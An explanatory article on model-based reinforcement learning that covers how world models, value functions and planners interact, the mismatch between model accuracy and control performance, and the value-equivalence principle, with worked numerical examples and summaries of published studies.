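# Reward-shaped world models in model-based reinforcement learning

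## Models, values, policies and planners, and what it means for them to be separate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The simplest agents learn only a rule that turns an observation into an action. More complex agents have several parts. A world model, or model, predicts what an action will lead to. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come, a policy proposes actions, and a planner uses the model to compare possible futures before the agent acts. Diagrams usually show these parts as labelled boxes connected by arrows.

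In many such agents, the boxes are parts of one neural network, and training adjusts the weights in all of them together to reduce a single loss (a measure of error). This doesn't guarantee that each box learns what its label describes. The policy may have learned to do some of the model's work, or the model may have learned only the facts about the environment that one particular value function needs.

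This matters because some methods for checking or changing an AI system's goal assume that the goal can be separated from the system's knowledge. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the search process inside a trained system and redirecting it toward a goal that researchers choose. A commenter under the post thought that the systems people care about would probably not contain such a search process.

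### Reward, return and value in a column of three squares

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

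Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a very small MDP that is enough to illustrate all the other terms. It has three squares in a column (top, middle and bottom) and two actions, up and down, which each move the agent one square. Going down from the bottom square ends the episode with a reward of 1. Going up from the top square also ends it, but that move and all others earn 0.

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards discounted:

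G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at the top and walks straight down collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. Discounting makes the short route better than the long one. If γ were 1, an agent in the middle square could go up first, turn round later and still get the same return as if it had gone straight down. If γ were 0, the reward would affect the agent's choice only when the agent was standing next to it.

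A policy gives a probability to each action in each state. A value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows a given policy. The last few words of that definition are easy to skip over, and they matter a good deal here. The same square has different values under different policies, and under different rewards:

| Policy and reward | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
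| Always down, reward at the bottom exit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Toss a coin, reward at the bottom exit | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Always up, reward moved to the top exit | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

To compute such numbers, an algorithm can start from a bad guess and apply the Bellman update again and again. The update replaces the value of a state by the expected reward of the next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads:

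V_new(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. For the always-down policy, with an initial guess of 0 everywhere, the first round of updates sets the bottom square to 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and leaves the others at 0. The second sets the middle square to 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the third sets the top square to 0.81, after which nothing changes. A variant that takes the best action in each state, instead of averaging over the policy's actions, arrives at the values of the best possible policy. Murphy shows that each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

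Each entry in a tabular value function depends on the reward, the transitions and the policy, even though no neural network is involved. Someone who inspects the value function to find the agent's goal will therefore find it mixed with a lot of information about the environment.

### Learning with a model and without one

The Bellman update as written needs T and R. A model-free agent does without them by letting the environment supply the next state. After each real move it nudges its estimate toward what it has just seen:

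V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where η is a step size. Suppose the bottom square already has value 1, the middle has 0, and η is 0.5. One step down from the middle raises its value to 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.45. The agent never learns that "down" leads from the middle to the bottom; it learns only that the middle is a better place to be than it had estimated.

A model-based agent has T and R, or approximations of them, and can predict the consequences of actions without taking them. Moerland and colleagues point out that a model lets an agent return to the same state repeatedly and try different actions, whereas in the real environment it must continue from whatever state it reached. They reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that combine a model with a learned policy or value function covering all states. The model need not be learned. AlphaZero, which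 learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, was given the rules of each game and learned only its policy and value function.

Zidan, Pan and colleagues note in *World Models* (2026) that researchers in model-based reinforcement learning often use "world model" to mean just a learned transition function and a reward predictor, while other communities use it more loosely for general-purpose simulators that support reasoning about causes and counterfactuals. The narrow sense is the useful one for agents built from parts, because it defines what the world model is supposed to do.

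In practice, a model is useful mainly because it can reduce the amount of data an agent needs. Rainbow, a strong model-free agent for Atari video games, learns from millions of frames, which Murphy equates to many days of play at normal speed, whereas a person needs minutes. A model could also allow an agent's knowledge to be separated from its goal. In principle, an agent that plans with its model can learn the model once, from data without rewards, and then use it to pursue any reward specified later.

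### Planning before acting and planning during training

Agents use their models at two different times. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates various sequences of actions in its model before each move and scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of its final state. It then takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model, as a leading example.

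In background planning, the model generates imaginary experience and a policy learns from it. When the agent acts, the policy chooses each action directly, without search. Dreamer, a family of agents that train in imagined video-game and control episodes, works this way.

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares the two planning methods in domains that require quick responses. Background planning did better when both methods were used in their classical versions. In their modern versions, decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent learned and planned together and when it had to transfer to a new task.

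The timing of planning determines how changes to a trained agent affect its behavior. If the agent plans at decision time, changing its model or reward can alter its next action. If it planned only in the background, the same change has no effect until someone retrains the policy, because the policy's weights already store what it learned from imagined experience. Many agents plan in both ways. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that MuZero's search both selects its actions and provides the targets from which its policy learns, so the trained policy already contains some of what the search found.

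### What shapes the latent state

When an agent sees images, an encoder network usually compresses each observation into a vector, the latent state, and the model predicts the next latent state rather than the next image. The model can therefore use only the information the encoder keeps, which depends on the training signal.

Three training signals are common. A reconstruction objective trains the latent state to retain enough information for a second network to reconstruct the observation. Reward and value prediction train it to retain whatever makes those predictions accurate. A self-predictive objective trains the model to predict the agent's own next latent state. Dreamer relies mainly on reconstruction, and MuZero mainly on predicting reward and value, along with the policy that its search recommends. Murphy's survey lists several agents that mix signals.

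Suppose each square in the column also has a lamp that is sometimes on and sometimes off, with no effect on reward. An agent trained to reconstruct its observations has to record the lamps in its latent state, while one trained only to predict reward and value does not. Both walk down the column equally well, so their scores are the same. But if the designers later decide to reward the agent for reaching lit squares, the first has the information it needs and the second may have discarded it.

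### Separate in the diagram, separate in the weights

"Separate" can describe either an agent's architecture or what its weights have learned. In a separate architecture, one module takes a state and an action and returns the next state, while another takes a state and returns a value. Anyone can verify this by reading the code, but that doesn't help much in determining what the weights have learned.

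The mechanism that pulls the two apart is simple enough. Suppose the encoder feeds a model that predicts reward, a value function and a policy, and the designers add up the errors:

L = L_reward + L_value + L_policy

Training changes each of the encoder's weights in proportion to the slope of L, which is the sum of the slopes of its three terms. An error in the value function therefore changes the latent state in which the model makes its predictions. If a function is easier to learn in the encoder than in the component named for it, the encoder may well learn it instead, and the loss is just as low.

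Giving each part its own network and its own loss removes this route, but the policy still affects the model by deciding which states the agent visits, and therefore what data the model trains on. An agent that always walks down from the middle square collects no evidence about what happens at the top exit. Murphy explains that when designers train a model first and plan with it later, the policy queries the model about states missing from its training data, gets unreliable predictions, and learns the wrong thing. The standard remedy is to alternate between improving the model and improving the policy. This helps performance, but it also ties the model's knowledge more closely to the states that one policy visits.

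The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a network with no planner in its diagram might still plan. Moerland and colleagues use "implicit model-based reinforcement learning" for systems that wrap model learning, planning or both into one larger optimisation, where a component may act like a model without having been trained on transitions. Murphy cites a theoretical result that an agent able to learn a policy for any multi-step goal must have implicitly learned a world model, whatever its diagram looks like. The diagram is therefore weak evidence for or against the presence of a model or planner, and finding out requires experiments.

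### Three questions to put to an agent

The first step is to establish which training signal shaped each part, usually by reading the loss function and noting where gradients flow. The training signal alone does not show what a part has learned, but it suggests what the part is likely to do well. For example, a model that was never trained to predict observations is unlikely to predict them well.

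The next question is whether a part does its stated job when tested alone. To test a model, the experimenter feeds in states and actions and compares the predictions with what the environment does. To test a policy, the experimenter lets it act without search. Value functions are harder to test because their estimates are correct only relative to a policy. An estimate of 0.38 for the middle square is correct for an agent that tosses coins but badly wrong for one that always walks down. Latent models are also harder to test because a predicted vector has no obvious counterpart in the world, so the experimenter needs a way to decode it before making a comparison.

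The hardest test is whether someone can replace one part, or give the agent a new goal, and have the rest still work. For instance, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned model with the true simulator, and its tree search with a different search. The column of squares shows how a part can pass every test in isolation and still fail this one.

Suppose an agent has a perfect transition model and the correct values for always walking down. The reward then moves from the bottom exit to the top exit, and the planner is given the new reward but keeps the old value function. The planner looks one step ahead. From the middle square, going up scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, because the old value of the top square is 0.81. Going down scores 0.9, because the old value of the bottom square is 1, so the agent goes down. At the bottom, the exit now gives no reward, so the agent returns to the middle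 and repeats the loop forever. The agent fails even though its model and its stated goal are correct, because its value function still reflects the old goal.

If the planner looks two steps ahead, the problem disappears, because its search from the middle now includes the reward for going up twice. That reward is worth 0.9, more than anything the old values predict. Two steps are enough with three squares, but in chess or a video game no search reaches the end of most lines of play, so the planner has to rely on a learned value function at some point. How well an agent adapts to a new goal therefore depends on how far ahead it searches compared with how much it relies on old estimates.

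Retargeting a trained network is harder still, since the researcher has to find the goal before replacing it. *The pointer resolution problem*, a forum post on Wentworth's proposal, lists the steps: identify the system's internal concept for the desired goal, identify a search process that can take a new target, and wire the concept into the search. *Searching for Goals*, a blog post, describes an attempt at something similar on a small reinforcement-learning agent in a toy open-ended environment. The experimenters found reflexes that they could partly redirect to other goals, but no long-horizon reasoning that they could redirect. This result comes from one agent, which may never have learned to plan and so may have had no search to retarget.

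## When a more accurate model gives worse control

A world model makes predictions, so the obvious way to test it alone is to measure how accurate they are. Designers usually train it on the same measure, adjusting the model until it assigns high probability to the transitions in a data set. A planner then uses the model to look for actions with a high return, even though return played no part in the model's training.

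Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this gap its name and tried to measure its effect. They write the agent's learning as two separate problems:

training: choose θ to maximize Σ log p_θ(s′|s,a)

control: choose actions to maximize the expected value of Σ r(s,a)

Here p_θ(s′|s,a) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the state that actually followed. The first sum, over recorded transitions, is the one-step log-likelihood. Researchers usually assume that raising it will also raise the return.

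### Three thousand models on two control tasks

The experiments used PETS, an agent that predicts the next state as a probability distribution. It plans at decision time by sampling many action sequences and resampling around the best ones. The two simulated tasks were cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and half cheetah, in which a two-legged robot has to run. Lambert and colleagues gathered 1,000 trained models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah. For each model, they computed the likelihood of held-out data and the average return over ten trials.

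How well a model's likelihood on held-out data predicted its return depended on where the data came from. On transitions from expert trajectories, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more, with a lot of scatter. This trend broke down as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend when the data was spread across all of it. Accuracy was a poor guide to return when averaged over all states, including those a competent agent never enters.

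A second experiment trained cartpole models on a grid of transitions covering the whole state space and measured the planner's return with each model after every epoch (one pass through the data). For the probabilistic models, return peaked at a very different epoch from the one with the lowest validation loss, so choosing a model by validation loss would have given a worse controller. After the peak, return declined while the loss was still slowly improving.

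Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a return of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its weights, that would lower the return without lowering the likelihood. The return fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, plans made with the original and altered models looked much alike except for a spike at one time step. The likelihood is averaged over thousands of transitions, so an error at one step barely changes it, but one bad action can be enough to drop the pole.

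This shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. Still, there is reason to expect trouble even without sabotage. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent optimizing against an accurate model may seek out the few states where the model is wrong. Conversely, a model's large errors can be harmless if they occur in states the policy never visits.

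Lambert and colleagues also tried a partial fix that weighted errors near the best trajectory more heavily than errors far from it. Each transition got a weight proportional to e^(−d), where d is its distance from an expert cartpole trajectory. This helped with small training sets, but results became more variable with larger ones. Models trained only on points very close to the expert trajectory did worse, because the planner samples its actions at random and drifts off that path. The method also needs the best trajectory in advance, and an agent that had it would have much less need for a model. Weighting by reward would be easy, but they expected it to make the model accurate around the target at the expense of the route there.

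### Background noise and a ball

Limited model capacity produces the simplest case of objective mismatch. Suppose each observation consists of two independent numbers with mean zero: the brightness of a flickering background (variance 100) and the position of a ball (variance 1). The flicker follows a fixed pattern, so a model could predict the next value of either number exactly from its current value, but only the ball affects the reward. The agent earns 1 if it moves to the side where the ball will be, and 0 otherwise.

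The model has room for one feature, which can be either number or a weighted sum of the two. If it keeps the background, it predicts the background perfectly, and its best guess for the ball is always 0. The expected squared error is 0 + 1 = 1. If it keeps the ball, the error is 100 + 0 = 100. Mixing the two doesn't help. A feature made of a parts background and c parts ball leaves an error of

101 − (100²a² + c²) / (100a² + c²),

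which is smallest, at 1, when c is zero. Training on squared error therefore discards the ball entirely.

| Feature kept | Squared error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ball | 100 | 1 |

With the background model, the planner can only guess left or right. It has a hundredth of the error and half the reward.

If both numbers were rescaled to variance 1, predicting either one would reduce the loss by the same amount. To make predicting the ball reduce the loss more, the designer has to multiply the ball's unscaled error by more than 100, which requires knowing that the ball determines the reward. A model with room for two features would predict both numbers and avoid the problem.

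A model that fits the data better by likelihood can also lead to worse decisions. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between two options, each of which produces one bit that determines the reward, followed by ten that don't affect it. For the better option, the reward bit is 1 with probability 0.8 and each of the other bits is 1 with probability 0.1. For the worse option, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The model has to use a single rate for all eleven bits of an option, so the best fit is the average of their probabilities, which is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for the better option and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for the worse one. A planner using this model always picks the worse option, but it would pick the better one if the model were fitted only to the reward bit. The paper compares this to the log of a program's run, which has a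 few tokens for the score and many more for progress.

### Do newer models still have the problem?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that they do, although all three are fairly small and they test different things.

In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a recurrent world model, of the type used in Dreamer, on LunarLander, a game in which a craft must touch down softly on a pad. They collected 872 episodes flown by people, using 750 for training and 122 for validation. They saved the model every five epochs and tested each of the 100 saved versions with a planner for 20 episodes. In the run they examined most closely, the smoothed return climbed to 153 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, although validation loss kept improving throughout.

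Return collapsed in five of eight training runs that differed only in their random seed, and one seed led to collapse on one type of graphics card but not on another. In Reacher, a second task used for contrast, none of eight runs collapsed.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a warning sign that didn't require flying the lander. They screened 108 summaries of the model's behavior on recorded data, and none passed their statistical test. The best candidate had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the first set of runs and roughly zero in twelve new ones. Earlier versions of their paper claimed that a measure they invented could pick good checkpoints, but the revised version withdraws the claim. They did find that the model seriously underestimated the penalty for crashing. The penalty is 100 points, but when the model simulated a crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a loss of only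 7 to 10. This also happened in the healthy runs, so it doesn't explain the collapses.

One game and a handful of collapses are too little evidence to tell how common the problem is, but they show that it can occur even while validation loss is falling.

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, asked the same question about a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts its own encoding of the next observation instead of the image. Errors in such an encoding have no natural units, so Cheung and He trained a decoder to read physical positions from encodings of real observations, froze it, and applied it to the model's predictions. They then trained an existing model for five more epochs and tested its planning after each one.

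On PushT, a block-pushing task, the first epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the remaining error by another 11%, and success rose by 0.2 percentage points. Across the fifteen checkpoints from the end of the first epoch onward (five epochs, three training seeds), the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, a 93% cut in error did not improve planning.

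The near-zero correlation is less informative than it looks because the errors span a narrow range and a single evaluation can't resolve differences below about 4 to 7 points. Including the starting checkpoint changes the correlation to −0.88, almost entirely because of the first epoch. Cheung and He checked whether the task had become too easy. Planning for blocks that started in rarely recorded positions succeeded only 80% of the time at first, which left room to improve, but it also stopped improving after one epoch. The study covers a single design with 15 million weights. It supports the view that large early gains in accuracy can help and later ones may not, roughly as happened in cartpole.

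Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, studied language models that act in two text environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). Some recent methods train such agents to predict the next observation, in the hope that they will then act better. Che and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights this way, rewarding predictions close in meaning to the observation that followed. In a second condition, they shuffled the targets, so the model was rewarded for matching a real observation from some other moment. In a third, they set the reward by coin flip.

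| Percent | No extra training | True targets | Mismatched targets | Coin-flip reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: correct predictions | 45.75 | 57.00 | 27.25 | 52.75 |
| ALFWorld: success, possible actions listed | 11.48 | 37.30 | 34.55 | 30.41 |
| ALFWorld: success, no list | 0.02 | 8.95 | 14.52 | 14.34 |
| ScienceWorld: correct predictions | 36.67 | 71.67 | 10.08 | 33.92 |
| ScienceWorld: success | 0.73 | 1.65 | 1.14 | 1.25 |

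Che and colleagues report that false targets lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points but lowered success, measured as pass@1 (the share of single attempts that complete the task), by only 0.51 to 2.75 points. These ranges include a variant in which the model learns from a teacher's predictions. They exclude ALFWorld without a list of actions, where the agent trained on false targets did better than the one trained on true ones. The 0.51-point drop comes from ScienceWorld, where every version failed more than 98% of the time, so the methods had little room to differ. The confidence intervals come from resampling tasks, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

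This experiment also differs from the cartpole one because no separate planner searches through the language model's predictions. Training on predictions changes the same weights that choose the actions, and can change them in ways that have little to do with prediction. In ALFWorld with listed actions, the untrained agent spent 24.7% of its steps repeating cycles of observations and actions. After any of the three kinds of training, the share was below 4%. A large part of the benefit may therefore come from reduced repetition. The finding undermines the inference that an agent that improves after training on predictions does so because it predicts better, but it doesn't show that a planner can work with a false model.

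### Four families of remedy

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers that propose solutions to this mismatch and sorted them into four families.

Distribution correction keeps the prediction loss but changes how much each piece of data counts. Most of an agent's data comes from older versions of its policy, and a model fitted equally to all of it can be worse on the most recent part. Most of these methods give more weight to transitions that resemble what the current policy encounters, and they update the weights as the policy changes. This resembles the cartpole re-weighting but does not need an expert trajectory. Another method corrects the imagined returns without changing the policy's training data. It multiplies each return by the ratio of the trajectory's probability in the real environment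 to its probability in the model.

Control as inference puts the model and the policy under one objective. It treats a high return as an event that has already been observed and asks which trajectories would have led to it. Eysenbach and colleagues' method belongs here. It trains the policy inside the model with an altered reward:

(1 − γ) log r(s,a) + log [ p(s′|s,a) / q(s′|s,a) ] − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

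where p is the real environment's transition probability and q the model's. The middle term penalizes transitions that the model produces more readily than the environment does. A classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones estimates it, since the agent doesn't know p. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the discounted sum of this reward in the model never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return, provided that rewards are positive and the classifier is perfect. Improving either the model or the policy then raises a guaranteed minimum.

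The best model for this objective gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its real probability times its return, so it differs from the true model. If two trajectories are equally likely in reality and have returns of 1 and 3, the model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Eysenbach and colleagues call this optimism and report that it can help exploration. But because the model's predictions depend on the reward, they don't match the environment's real probabilities, and a new reward would require a different model.

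Value-equivalence methods, the largest family in the survey, require a model to be accurate only where its errors would change value estimates. Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the network, so training can trace a poor decision back through the planner and adjust the model's weights. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues considered this a solution in theory but noted that existing versions were hard to scale to complex systems.

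### The case for accuracy anyway

If a model is exactly right in every state, it predicts the true return of every plan, so the best plan in the model is also the best plan in the real environment, whatever the reward. The experiments don't contradict this, because none of their models came close to being right everywhere. The LunarLander model became more accurate in states that human pilots had visited, but that is weak evidence about its accuracy in the states its own planner reached.

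For models that are only nearly right, a result known as the simulation lemma limits the damage. Wei and colleagues give a version of it in which the error in a policy's predicted return is at most

[ √2 γR / (1 − γ)² ] √ε_model + [ 2√2 γR / (1 − γ)² ] √ε_policy

R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. ε_model bounds the average divergence between the model's predictions and the real transitions, on states visited by the policy that collected the data. ε_policy bounds how far the new policy diverges from that older one.

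The guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10. To guarantee an error of at most 1, even for the policy that collected the data, the model's divergence must be below about 0.00006. If the model is perfect on that data but the new policy diverges from the old one by 0.01, the bound is 25, more than the largest possible gap of 20 between two returns. Real errors may be far smaller than this worst case, but the lemma guarantees little for an agent that is supposed to move away from its old policy. Wei and colleagues add that a model with limited capacity may never reach zero error, even with unlimited data.

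Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, accept that global accuracy is sufficient for planning, but argue that it is unnecessary and that a model of finite capacity can't achieve it. In their view, recent work on video-generating world models repeats the problem of objective mismatch by judging models on how realistic their videos look. They don't object to that standard for models meant only to produce video, but they want stronger evidence for claims that a model can guide a robot.

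The better argument for accuracy is that an accurate model isn't tied to one task. A model that represents only a ball can't help an agent that is later rewarded for tracking the background. Lambert and colleagues tested a mild change of goal on cartpole. They took models trained while the agent was balancing the pole at the center of the track, then gave the planner rewards for balancing it elsewhere, without retraining the models. The planner succeeded near the center but did worse farther out, where the agent had collected little data. The models had been trained only to predict states, with no reward in their loss, but the task the agent was doing when it collected the data still limited which new goals they could be used for.

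## The value-equivalence principle

For each action, a planner that uses Bellman updates averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under its model. Two models that give the same averages lead to the same plans, even if they assign different probabilities to the next states.

Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski turned this observation into a training loss in 2017 and called it value-aware model learning. As *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the loss penalizes each prediction according to the difference it makes to a value function V. For one state and action it is

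[ Σₛ′ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]²

where p̂ is the model's transition probability and p the environment's. If this is zero for every state and action, a Bellman update computed with the model equals one computed with the environment.

When the agent starts learning the model, it doesn't yet know the value function, which it needs the model to find. The 2017 method therefore trains the model against the worst case in a class of possible value functions. In 2018 Farahmand replaced the worst case with the agent's current estimate of the value function, so that the model and the estimate improve in turn.

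When the class of value functions is broad enough, the worst-case method comes close to requiring ordinary predictive accuracy. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that minimizing its loss is equivalent to minimizing the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the match is exact when the class contains every function that changes no faster than a set rate between states. For a smaller class, the distance is only an upper limit on the loss. Any reduction in what the model must learn, compared with ordinary prediction, therefore comes from the value functions that the designer leaves out.

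### Equal updates from different models

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defined a relation between models that makes this choice explicit. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, write B_π v for the result of a Bellman update with the environment's rewards and transition probabilities, and B̃_π v for the same update with the model's. Now choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱. The model is value equivalent to the environment with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

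B̃_π v = B_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

A planner that evaluates only these policies and applies the update only to these functions gets the same numbers from the model as from the environment. The functions don't have to be correct values of any policy. A planner that starts from a bad guess and improves it step by step needs the model to give correct updates for the bad guesses too.

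The definition does not require the model to predict the next state correctly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes value-aware learning as a task-relevant misspecification, in which the model still yields correct values even where it predicts observations incorrectly.

### A wrong prediction with the right value

Suppose an action leads to state s₁ or state s₂ with equal probability. State s₁ has a value of 10 and s₂ a value of 0. The model instead predicts, with certainty, a third state s₃, which has a value of 5. Leaving out the discount, which scales both sides equally, the averages are

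environment: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

model: 1 × 5 = 5

The model is wrong about the next state every single time, and the update is exact.

Now the designers change the reward so that s₁ and s₂ are both worth 10 and s₃ is worth 0. The environment's average rises to 10, while the model's falls to 0. If the agent also has a safe action worth 6, it was right to choose that action under the old reward. It still chooses it under the new reward and gets 4 less than it could, even though its new goal is correct and the environment's transitions have not changed.

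The transition model partly depends on the old reward. Predicting s₃ was acceptable only because the old reward put its value halfway between the other two. If s₃ had been worth 2, the same prediction would have failed the test, even though the environment's dynamics would have been the same. Replacing the reward function and recomputing every value doesn't help, because the transition probabilities were fitted to the old values.

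Mazes produce the same ambiguity without contrived numbers. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) considers a deterministic maze with one rewarded goal, where the best possible value of a square at distance d from the goal is γ^d. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values don't determine which of them an action leads to. Training on enough different goals can remove the ambiguity.

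Some methods deliberately allow predicted states to differ from the real ones. *VPFlow* (2026), which learns to reach goals from recorded data, requires only that a predicted state have the same value as the real one, meaning that both lie on the same level set of the value function.

### How the acceptable models run out

The three-state example also shows how extra functions exclude wrong models. Let the model give probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ to the three states. They sum to 1, and the old values require

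10q₁ + 0q₂ + 5q₃ = 5.

Any model that gives s₁ and s₂ equal probability satisfies both conditions, whatever probability it gives s₃. Adding the new values to 𝒱 gives a second equation, 10q₁ + 10q₂ = 10, which forces q₃ to be zero. This leaves only the true probabilities of one half, one half and zero.

Grimm and colleagues worked out how fast this happens in general. With |S| states and |A| actions, a transition model consists of |S|²|A| numbers. Each combination of a policy and a function adds one linear equation per state, so m policies and k functions add |S|mk equations. Subtracting the equations from the unknowns gives a limit on the dimension of the set of value-equivalent models, which is roughly the number of ways in which a model can still vary:

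dimension ≤ |S|²|A| − |S|mk = |S|(|S||A| − mk)

The result assumes that the rewards are known. It also requires that no function in 𝒱 is a weighted sum of the others, and that no policy can be formed by mixing the others state by state.

With 10 states and 4 actions, a model has 400 transition probabilities, of which 360 can vary freely because the probabilities for each state and action sum to 1. With four policies and three functions, the upper limit on the number still free is 10 × (40 − 12) = 280. With ten functions it is 10 × (40 − 40) = 0, so only the true model remains. The formula can overstate the remaining freedom because it ignores the rule that probabilities sum to 1. In the three-state example, two functions were enough to leave only the true model.

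The number of policies matters as much as the number of functions. With two policies and ten functions, the limit is 10 × (40 − 20) = 200. More functions can't lower it, because ten already span every function on ten states. Two policies don't give enough equations to separate the effects of four actions. The simplest complete set has one policy for each action, and each policy takes its action in every state.

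The true model is value-equivalent for any Π and 𝒱, but the agent's network may be unable to represent it. In that case, a large enough 𝒱 rules out every model the network can represent. Designers with a small network therefore have a reason to keep 𝒱 small, but a small 𝒱 also allows models like the one that predicts s₃.

The agent's limits sometimes determine which functions the model can ignore. If an agent groups states into clusters and gives every state in a cluster the same value, its planner can't distinguish between states in the same cluster. The model then only needs the right probabilities of moving from one cluster to another.

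### Tests against maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood can fail to find an exactly value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. Grimm and colleagues prove this with a restricted model that has one parameter per state, the probability of staying there, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other states.

Suppose, for example, that an agent in the first of three states stays there with probability 0.6, moves to the second with probability 0.4 and never reaches the third, but the model must give the second and third states equal probability. Maximum likelihood sets the probability of staying to 0.6 and gives the other two states 0.2 each. If the second state has a value of 10 and the others 0, the true average value of the next state is 4, but the fitted model's is 2. A model that sets the probability of staying to 0.2 gives the other states 0.4 each. It greatly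 underestimates how often the agent stays, but its average for this value function is exactly 4.

The experiments used Four Rooms (a small grid of connected rooms), Catch (a paddle has to catch a falling ball) and cart-pole. Grimm and colleagues collected transitions with a random policy. They then fitted one model by maximum likelihood and another with a value-equivalence loss, which adds up the differences between the two sides of the definition. They computed a policy in each model and measured how well it did in the real environment.

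The experiments limited the models' capacity by passing every prediction through a bottleneck narrower than the number of states. In cart-pole, where the models were neural networks, the bottlenecks were between layers. Π contained one policy per action. 𝒱 contained either the value functions of randomly generated policies (in Four Rooms and Catch) or functions of a kind that the agent itself could represent (in Catch and cart-pole).

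Over 30 runs of each setting, value-equivalent models trained with the first recipe gave better policies than maximum-likelihood models at every capacity reported, and the advantage was clearest when capacity was most limited. The second recipe also mostly did better, sometimes by a wide margin. These results support the claim that a small model should use its capacity to represent what the planner will use. However, the problems were small, and the policies were judged on the same reward that had shaped the models, so the results don't show how well the models would work if the goal changed.

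### Proper value equivalence

The 2020 definition left designers to choose 𝒱 themselves, and including every function brings back the true model with all its irrelevant detail. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, removed the choice by asking what happens when the planner applies the update many times. They call a model order-k equivalent if k updates in a row give the same result in the model as in the environment. As k grows without limit, the updates converge to the value function of the policy from any starting guess, and the condition becomes

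ṽ_π = v_π for every π in Π

where ṽ_π is the value function of π in the model and v_π its value function in the environment. A model that satisfies this is proper value equivalent with respect to Π. Only the policies remain to be chosen.

In the three-state example, suppose s₁, s₂ and s₃ each end the episode, with rewards of 10, 0 and 5. Every policy then has the same values in those states, and the model that predicts s₃ is proper value equivalent for all policies. The earlier definition excluded this model because of the function that assigns 10, 10 and 0 to the states. That function isn't any policy's value function under these rewards, so the new definition doesn't include it.

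Proper value equivalence also lets a model permanently ignore irrelevant parts of the state. For example, the lamps in the column of squares can behave in any way in the model. The older definition, when it includes every function, requires the model to represent the lamps' behavior correctly.

Grimm and colleagues proved that matching the values of all deterministic policies is enough for optimal planning. A deterministic policy takes one fixed action in each state, and in a finite problem at least one such policy is optimal. If the model gives each of these policies its true value, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment.

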